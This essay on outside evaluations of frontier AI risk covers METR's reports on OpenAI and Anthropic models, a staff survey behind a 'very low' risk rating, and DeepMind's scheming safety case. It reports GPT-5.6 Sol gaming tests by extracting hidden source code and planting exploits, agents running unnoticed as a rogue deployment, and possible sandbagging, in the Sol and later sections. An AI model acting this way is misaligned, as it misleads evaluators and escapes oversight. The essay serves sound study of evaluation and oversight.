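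OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, later, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and did not change its conclusions or tone. METR's Lucas Sato gave a similar assurance about the GPT-5 report and listed what METR had redacted from it: details and wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that OpenAI received on 1 August. So in August 2025 readers knew that a checklist existed but could not examine it fully, and by November they could read a summary.

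METR also pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI used this right. But a developer is more likely to block an alarming report than a reassuring one, so a reader who sees only reassuring reports should give them somewhat less weight. METR advised readers not to treat this arrangement as robust oversight.

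### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

How METR treated cheating had made little difference for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it made a very large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

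When a model cheats on a task, nobody learns whether it could have done the task honestly. METR handled the missing result in three ways.

| Cheating attempts | Assumption about honest ability | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | The model could not have done the task | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | The model would have done about as well as on similar tasks where it did not cheat | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
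| Counted as successes | The model could have done the task | More than 270 hours | None given |

For a person working 40 hours a week, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years.

The estimates spread so far apart because they depend on a small number of long tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its test suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. METR did not publish how the model did on those 31, but as an invented example, suppose it completes 12 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 9. Its success rate on long tasks is 39% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those tasks are excluded, and 71% if cheating counts as success. In the first case, the success curve has already fallen below 50% among the long tasks. In the other two, it is still above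 50% where the suite starts to run out of tasks, so the horizon is an extrapolation. METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range its suite can measure reliably.

Discarding the cheating attempts is sound only if the missing results are unrelated to how the model would have done without cheating. A model probably cheats more often on tasks that are difficult for it, in which case the results are missing not at random and 71 hours is too high. The model may also cheat on tasks it could do, because cheating is quicker. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat, so some of the missing results may reflect unclear instructions.

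METR's standard rule counts attempts that involve cheating as failures. This is a sensible way to measure useful work, but it fills in every missing result with the value that makes the model look least capable. In a safety decision, high ability is the worse case, so the worst-case bound comes from counting those attempts as successes.

The right rule for scoring cheating also depends on the danger being assessed, so when cheating is this common, a single horizon cannot serve for both automated AI research and rogue replication. An AI that fakes its results is not much use as a researcher, so counting cheating as failure seems better for automated AI research. Rogue replication, however, depends partly on finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of that skill.

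METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The obvious next test would be to close the loopholes, make the rules explicit and rerun the affected tasks. Each attempt made without cheating would replace an assumption with a result. Because the estimate depends on so few long tasks, about a dozen such attempts might narrow it considerably.

### Whether the conclusion depends on the score

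METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities, METR believed that the model was not significantly better than the best existing ones at software and research tasks.

METR's November 2025 argument would support this conclusion only under the standard scoring rule. That rule gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, below the 20 hours METR had then judged acceptable, although the interval extends to 40. The other two rules give 71 hours, three and a half times that limit, and 270 hours, more than thirteen times. A horizon above 20 hours does not prove danger, since METR never said where danger begins, but the earlier argument does not cover it, so METR had to rely on other evidence.

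Whether METR's forecast held also depends on how cheating is counted. METR had projected a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026 for models that OpenAI might be using internally. GPT-5.6 Sol is a fair test of that projection if OpenAI had it in use by late April, 60 days before METR's report of 26 June. The model's result is within the projected limit if cheating counts as failure, and far above it under the other two rules.

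If the model also cheated on the benchmarks, cheating would have raised its scores, so the unremarkable results are even more reassuring. But OpenAI chose what to share, and METR's summary does not name the benchmarks. If the best models already scored close to 100% on some of them, a much stronger model could not have stood out on those.

Suppose the trend alone implies a 2% chance that a new model makes the leap to full automation. If the benchmarks had a 90% chance of revealing such a leap, unremarkable scores lower the probability to 0.2%. If they had only a 30% chance of revealing it, the probability falls to 1.4%. It stays low in both cases mainly because it started low. The low estimate therefore depends mostly on the trend, which can't be used to detect a new model's departure from it.

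METR also built the trend partly from its own earlier time horizons. It publishes these on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that it may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. Such gaps need not bias the trend, but leaving out models because they cheated too much to measure would be more serious, since those models might also be the most capable.

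So the conclusion holds under all three scoring rules only because it hardly depends on the horizon. It was probably correct, since full automation of AI research is a very high bar, and METR's autumn study of Anthropic found that AI was speeding up research there mainly by assisting people. The conclusion is also narrower than the one from November 2025. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol, not the models OpenAI might build in the following six months, and it rules out full automation without putting a limit on partial speed-ups.

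Without OpenAI's contribution, METR would have had only the trend and a measurement it did not trust. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version of the model without the usual safeguards, and supplied reports of internal incidents and updated answers to METR's questions about risk. Outsiders can check METR's reasoning about the horizon because the three figures are public, but they cannot check the benchmark evidence that partly supports the conclusion.

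METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had caught and reported incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR can consistently treat both frequent and rare misbehaviour as possible grounds for concern, because a fall in detected misbehaviour can come from better conduct or from a lower detection rate, and no one can tell which from the count alone.

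### Absences of evidence and silent withdrawals

Earlier in 2026, METR had tried a broader assessment that covered whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust.

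METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among the grounds for its findings on both abilities and alignment. One example may be METR's statement that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. As with a clean test record, the strength of this evidence depends on the chance that METR would have heard of such an action. Somebody at the company must notice it and tell METR. If each step has a 70% chance of happening, METR would hear of about half of the cases, and hearing of none would roughly halve the odds that one had occurred.

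Neither chance is easy to estimate. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that for two months nobody noticed what a group of OpenAI's agents was doing, and that OpenAI limited METR's later investigation to one week of that period.

METR openly described what it left out of the Frontier Risk Report. The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said it made these choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies. The lack of criticism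 of a particular company therefore doesn't show that METR found nothing to criticise.

The companies could also withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. A company that expects to look bad has more reason to withdraw, so any missing results could well be missing not at random. Suppose six companies had started, two of them had a serious problem, and one of those two had left. The published report would then show a problem at one company in five, when the true figure was one in three. Nothing in METR's account suggests that this happened, and the report was unflattering to the companies that stayed.

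The option may well have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt. But METR could keep the option and still publish the number of companies that started, without naming any that left. Readers need that number to calculate a worst-case bound. If they knew that six companies had started and five had finished, for example, they could assume that the sixth had a serious problem.

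Some of the terms were better than before. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas OpenAI had that right in METR's evaluations of its models. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

### Later reports

Not every later exercise included these improvements. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over 10 business days. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and METR approved the final text. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reported that METR had found moderate gains and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

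METR said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold in its policies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model nevertheless cited external testing to support its conclusion about one such threshold. The company said its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development caused by AI, and that the outside findings were "consistent with this determination". This is weak support, because a model's scores on five tasks would probably look much the same whether the company's research was going 1.7 or 2.2 times as fast.

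METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research more directly between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and staff interviews, and it changed how METR reports missing evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR in turn could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. By its account, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. There were gaps in what METR itself saw, too. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes it as writing that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases as too sensitive. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better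 AI systems.)

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The public evidence alone is less decisive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other defensible analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff also suggested faster improvement but were hard to interpret, and METR (2026) had already reviewed the company's use of such evidence in May.

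The uncertainty matters because Anthropic had said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of development, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether that is true. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the total pace has doubled, AI alone makes development 1.8 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier pace, which is well within METR's range.

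The redactions also affected how close the company appeared to be to that line. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence accurately described the central estimate but left out how small an increase would make it false.

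Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but it would not prevent a second group of assessors from examining the same evidence under the same terms and publishing only whether they agreed.

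The tests are becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". This makes information from inside the companies more important, including the kind that METR previously had to accept on OpenAI's word. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to analyse whether a developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. The table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave only OpenAI's unverified answer to that question.

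## The staff survey behind a "very low" risk rating for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic needed other evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 because the model had passed most of the tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability. It turned to a survey of 16 of its own staff. The survey was the main support for one of the four ratings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's first periodic assessment of catastrophic risks under its new policy.

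The rating concerned automated research, meaning AI that does research and development by itself and so greatly speeds up a technical field. Anthropic feared this could upset the balance of power between countries, or give dangerous new technology to AI systems with goals of their own. It thought more could be at stake here than in any of the other three categories. But it rated the risk "very low", the lowest of the four ratings, because it believed Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to automate research.

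Anthropic's tests gave little support for that belief. The model scored 0.61 on one set of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the abilities of an entry-level researcher. In a code-optimisation task, it made a program 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the program 300 times faster. Anthropic's models seemed to be improving at a fairly steady pace, but the company had low confidence in that estimate. In the model's system card, Anthropic described a "gray zone" in which the margin to the threshold was unclear, and it based its decision mainly on the survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the choice of safeguards but was dismayed that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and added that every other developer's system was worse.

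### The question and the follow-up

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). Eleven thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Earlier surveys had focused on heavy users, but this one deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles.

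Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It had reason to check, because several had given other answers that did not fit, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. According to the system card, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

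That was not quite accurate. Anthropic later told METR, which reviewed this part of the Risk Report, that one of the five had never directly answered the question. After the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not given a direct answer.

The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic singled out the people whose answers implied more risk, though some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. The follow-up could therefore lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. METR had made a similar correction in the opposite direction when it looked for faulty tasks only among GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures.

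### METR's review

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review in April 2026, and both came out in May. The original covers the Risk Report as METR received it. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assumes two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing.

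One expected correction was to disclose the missing answer, which METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for counting as a no. The other was to add the word "modest", because the survey had asked only about modest improvements to tools and scaffolding. A respondent who thought these would not be enough might have expected more from ambitious ones. In the code-optimisation task, experimental scaffolding had more than doubled the model's best result.

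Neither correction would address METR's other objections. The survey's title named the safety level that the answers would help rule in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities. It also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It classed these problems and the small sample as minor.

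METR was more concerned about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its own randomised trials with programmers had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. The survey also gives some reason for doubt, since estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that spread may be real, because the participants did different jobs.

Even accurate answers would not have settled how large the risk was. METR pointed out that AI could speed up AI progress enormously without full automation, for example if it wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction of research.

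Anthropic also used AI research as an "early proxy" for every other field, from robotics to cyberwarfare, because it understands AI research best. That is a good reason to measure AI research, but it doesn't support the assumption that AI will automate this field first. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally one that compared the model with human experts in several fields. Anthropic's system card contains some evidence that another field could come first, since Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all the company's cyber tests and shown abilities that Anthropic had expected only later. Solving hacking puzzles is far from automating a field of research, but the assumption deserves its own entry in a missing-evidence register.

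### What the missing answer could change

The table counts the survey in four ways. The last column treats the participants as a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff.

| Treatment of the answers | Staff who thought replacement more likely than not | 95% upper bound on the share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answer counted as a no, as Anthropic reported | 0 of 16 (0%) | 17% |
| Missing answer left out | 0 of 15 (0%) | 18% |
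| Missing answer counted as a yes | 1 of 16 (6%) | 26% |
| First answers, before the follow-up | 5 of 16 (31%) | 55% |

For 0 of 15, the bound comes from solving (1 − p)^15 = 0.05. The 3/n shortcut would give 20%, which is slightly too high for a group this small. All four bounds are rough because Anthropic deliberately chose a mix of roles instead of sampling at random.

Counting the missing answer as a yes gives a worst-case bound. In general, if a survey covers *n* people, of whom *k* say yes and *m* do not answer, the share who would say yes lies between

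k/n and (k + m)/n.

Here that is between 0 and 1 in 16. Economists call these limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They require no assumption about why an answer is missing, but they can be wide. The distance between them is *m*/*n*, the share of answers missing, so a larger survey with the same share missing does not narrow them. If none of the five had replied to the follow-up, and Anthropic had treated all their answers as missing, the bounds would have been 0 and 31%.

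A milder assumption gives a narrower range, but it needs a justification. Leaving the person out and reporting 0 of 15 assumes that their view would have resembled everyone else's. This would be reasonable if the answer were missing at random, for example because the person was on leave. But this person was one of the five who had first given a higher answer, so the other 15 are a poor comparison.

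The four others who had first given higher answers are a better guide to what the fifth would have said. All four ended up below 50%, which suggests that the fifth would have too. However, even if half of such people would have kept to their first answer, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of seeing all four change their minds. Anthropic told METR that the fifth person "was clearly answering something different". This is a good reason not to count the first answer as a yes, but it doesn't establish how the person would have answered the actual question, and asking again would have been the simplest way to find out.

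The missing answer was unlikely to change Anthropic's decision either way. The company set no pass mark in advance, but it expected a model that crossed the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all of its research areas. One in 16 is not many, but five in 16 is harder to dismiss, so the follow-up affected the result much more than the missing answer did.

### Why "below 50%" cannot support "very low"

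The percentages in the table describe staff opinion, not the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. If all 16 participants had put that probability at 45%, the survey would still have found nobody who thought it more likely than not. If one of the 16 had been convinced, that would not make the probability 6%. A survey of 1,600 staff would measure opinion at Anthropic more precisely, but people who use the same model with the same tools can all be wrong in the same way.

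The survey lost much more information through its answer options than through the missing reply. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

Worst-case bounds on the average probability that staff had in mind show the difference. If all 16 had chosen the lowest option, the average could lie anywhere from 0 to 50%. With 15 people in that range and one who could have meant anything from 0 to 100%, the upper limit is

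(15 × 50% + 100%) / 16 = 53%.

The missing answer adds three percentage points to a range that was already 50 points wide.

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. If 15 people had chosen the "<1%" option and one had not answered, the upper limit on the average would have been about 7%, nearly all of it from the missing answer. Anthropic would have had a good reason to follow up on that answer. With the options Anthropic used, even a complete set of answers could not distinguish a very low probability from one close to 50%.

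Even if staff had privately put the chance of replacement at 40%, the risk of a catastrophe might still have been very low. A model that can replace a junior researcher may be far from automating a whole field, and automating a field would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. If each of those further steps had a 5% chance, the risk would be 40% × 5% × 5%, or 0.1%. Anthropic based the rating on the model's limited capabilities rather than on this argument, and said that its staff had no agreed figure for the likelihood of a catastrophe from automated research.

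### Why METR agreed with the rating

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original Risk Report. It agreed that the risk was very low because it had also tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it was substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and other internal evidence. This helped, but METR still needed the evidence from its own tests and the public's experience to reach its conclusion.

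The lack of public reports is fairly strong evidence against full automation, which would be hard to miss in a model that anybody can use. If there was a 90% chance that somebody would have reported full automation by then, the lack of reports lowers an initial probability of 10% to about 1%. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a partial speed-up, because a company that had doubled the pace of its research with Opus 4.6 would have less to show outsiders and a commercial reason to keep quiet.

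This evidence also came too late for the original decision, because nobody had months of public experience with Opus 4.6 when Anthropic published the rating in February. The rating was probably correct but poorly supported at the time.

The effect on safeguards was limited because Anthropic had not relied on the survey alone. The model already had ASL-3 protections, and the company had prepared the separate sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic also cited its low ratings in all four categories to support the broader claim that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society.

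### The survey for the next model

Anthropic ran another survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before METR's review came out. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported that one of 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but this time published the answers without one. This was an improvement because readers could see the first answers and decide how much to discount them.

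The first answers were very similar for the two models, at 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview and 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic found that Mythos Preview had improved by more than the earlier trend. The samples may be too small to show a real difference, and staff may expect more of a replacement as models get better. But if a large gain in ability barely changes the answers, the survey is a poor way to detect when a model crosses the threshold.

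Anthropic gave the survey less weight this time. It relied mainly on daily experience with the model and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders, and published examples of the model's failures to help explain it. In one example, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of them with identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. The threshold had also changed from full automation alone to either replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or dramatically speeding up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

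By August, Anthropic had a test with a finer scale, which measured how well models could substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and a newer internal model, called Model 2, scored 62.8% (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic does not intend to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). METR could check the rating for Opus 4.6 against months of public use, but Model 2 will have no such record.

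## Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and its outside review

Anthropic's "very low" rating for Claude Opus 4.6 depended on steps the company never wrote down, such as how it got from 16 employees' opinions to a conclusion about what the model could do. A safety case is a structured argument that makes such steps explicit and uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, which is when an AI covertly pursues aims its developers do not share.

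### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the office agent rarely obeys hidden instructions". The evidence might be a pilot of 1,000 customer-months without a known incident. The argument connects the two, in this example by reasoning that later customers will receive much the same documents as those in the pilot. Large claims break down into smaller ones, so a full case looks like a tree, with one claim at the top and evidence at the ends of the branches.

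*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater, or reason to doubt a case. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, such as news of several incidents at another company. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, such as a finding that reviewers catch only half of all incidents. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, if the pilot ended before any attacker had heard of the agent, its clean record is accurate but is weak evidence about next year.

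### DeepMind's argument

In DeepMind's paper, Mary Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its aims were bad. This is called an inability argument. It does not require proving that the model's aims are good, which would be harder.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its circumstances, to cause severe harm. It then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, which is all it needed to show because both are required.

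DeepMind supported the first branch with research papers, expert opinion and its own threat modelling. It based the stealth requirement on a comparison with employees, reasoning that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second branch, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, using tasks that stood in for real situations.

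DeepMind also listed reasons why its own argument might fail:

| Step in the argument | Defeaters that DeepMind listed |
|---|---|
| Severe harm would take top human-level stealth | An AI may act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities than a person, or have some other ability beyond human understanding |
| Oversight of AI is at least as strong as oversight of staff | Reviewers may face too much AI-written code, and commercial pressure may weaken oversight |
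| The tests reflect the abilities that matter | The tasks may be too hard or too specific |
| Poor results show a lack of ability | The model may have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, better software around it may bring out more ability, and the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy |

DeepMind called these defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold for the near future, including for immediate successors within four months. That period ended long ago, so the case does not cover Google's current models.

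### What the reviewers found

The outside review appeared in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months. It was the first safety case for some of them, but Robin Bloomfield had co-written *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method they used. That paper recommends recording defeaters in the case itself, along with what was done about them.

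The reviewers first read the paper separately to avoid influencing each other, then divided up the work. Two checked the logic step by step. Others weighed the evidence, modelled the system and wrote "counter-cases", which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. All of them tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's bias towards its own case. They listed 20 logical objections, or "defeaters", half of which DeepMind had already named.

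Some of the gaps concerned what DeepMind claimed. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned. It did not mention scheming, so it also covered other failures that the argument never addressed. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the paper, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

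The reviewers then challenged the stealth requirement with two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved stealth, so both contradict the premise behind DeepMind's stealth requirement, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, which makes them poor evidence of what an AI could do on purpose.

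The evidence for the second branch was weaker than one would expect from the number of tests. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one pattern, and the reviewers thought the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, two meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. Overall, the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tasks of this kind, but only weakly supported the claim DeepMind needed, that the model lacked these abilities in real use, where it might have memory and extra tools.

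The review may have been stricter than the paper deserved. The reviewers applied the standard for a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case for one or had published it as exploratory research. They also worked from public documents, and DeepMind may have had a fuller, unpublished risk analysis. By publishing its argument and its own doubts, DeepMind made itself easier to criticise than a developer that publishes neither. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

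DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review contains no response from the company, so readers cannot tell which objections DeepMind accepts.

### When a doubt may remain

The reviewers' most important complaint was that DeepMind listed defeaters, or reasons its safety argument might fail, without estimating how much risk they left or explaining why that risk was acceptable. For example, DeepMind said the model may have underperformed on purpose, but readers can't tell whether it thought the chance was 1% or 30%.

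The reviewers propose that a finished safety case for a safety-critical system may leave a doubt (a "defeater") unresolved only if somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted the remaining risk. Otherwise the developer has to refute the doubt, or change the system or the argument until the doubt no longer applies.

DeepMind could assess the doubt created by noisy human scores by calculating how far the scores would have to move before the model counted as equal to the best humans. The safety team would then communicate the result to whoever decides on the release, and that person would either explicitly accept the risk or hold the model back. METR's table of OpenAI's assurances met only the communication requirement, since it listed the assumptions for readers but gave no estimate of the risk if they were false.

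The rule can require an assessment that nobody can make. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found an example in a template for a cyber safety case. A developer cannot test for types of attack that nobody has invented, so the template relies on monitoring to spot them after release. If the monitoring is in doubt, the rule requires an estimate of the harm from these unknown attacks. They suggest putting more weight on resilience here. A decision-maker could also accept the doubt without an estimate, but the record should then state that this was a judgement.

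Two of the reviewers later tried to reuse DeepMind's case for a hypothetical company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software, and hopes to rely on DeepMind's case instead of writing a new one.

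RobotCorp could not rely on DeepMind's safety case. The case assumed DeepMind's internal oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The reviewers had also set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million, and the defeaters were still unresolved. The team built a new case around controls on the agent and listed 18 defeaters with a status and severity for each, of which 17 remained unresolved. RobotCorp's decision therefore changed from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

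The RobotCorp exercise also produced a register of things the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well the person understands the item and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the person must close the gap, justify relying on someone else's knowledge, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. Otherwise, the gap can stay. The "effect on the decision" field in a missing-evidence register applies the same test. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds a record of the reasoning when someone dismisses a defeater, so that a later reviewer can check it.

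RobotCorp could still change its plans because the doubts came up early. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases in general for starting too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. A developer that writes its first safety case for a finished model has few options left if it finds a serious defeater.

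### Putting confidence into numbers

Someone deciding on a release will want to know how much the remaining doubts matter together. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried two ways of calculating this on a small part of the cyber safety case, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its AI offline within seven days. That would require monitoring to detect the attack within one day, staff to revise the safety case within the next five, and the developer to switch off the AI within one more.

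Each of these three steps rests on a piece of evidence and an assumption, for example that a shutdown rehearsal resembled a real emergency. A further assumption is that no time is lost between the steps. That makes seven elements, and the claim is supported only if all seven hold. If they are independent, the confidence in the claim is their product:

P(claim) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

With invented values between 60% and 90%, the product is 17%. The second method adds up the doubts instead:

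P(claim) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

This lower limit holds whether or not the elements are independent. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the limit is zero. To reach 95% confidence overall by either method, each of the seven elements would need about 99.3% confidence, and a whole safety case has many more elements than that.

A confidence of 17% is the chance that the argument supports its claim, so it does not imply an 83% chance of disaster. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. The danger also depends on how likely harm is when the argument fails, as in the particle collider example.

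Shared causes complicate the calculation. If one capable, well-funded team handles all three steps of the shutdown, the steps will tend to succeed together, and the true confidence is higher than the product. In DeepMind's second branch, shared causes lower confidence instead, because the branch needs only one ability to be missing. Suppose each set of tests has a 10% chance of wrongly finding an ability absent. If the errors are independent, both sets are wrong only 1% of the time. But a model that recognised the tests could underperform on both. If there is a 5% chance that it did, confidence in the branch cannot exceed 95%, however many similar tests DeepMind adds. In the RobotCorp exercise, Barrett and colleagues rated this reliance on a single method as a defeater of high severity.

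### Which defeater to investigate first

Barrett, Fox and colleagues would first investigate defeaters that break the logic of the argument, and then those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case. They rank the rest with a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is true + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

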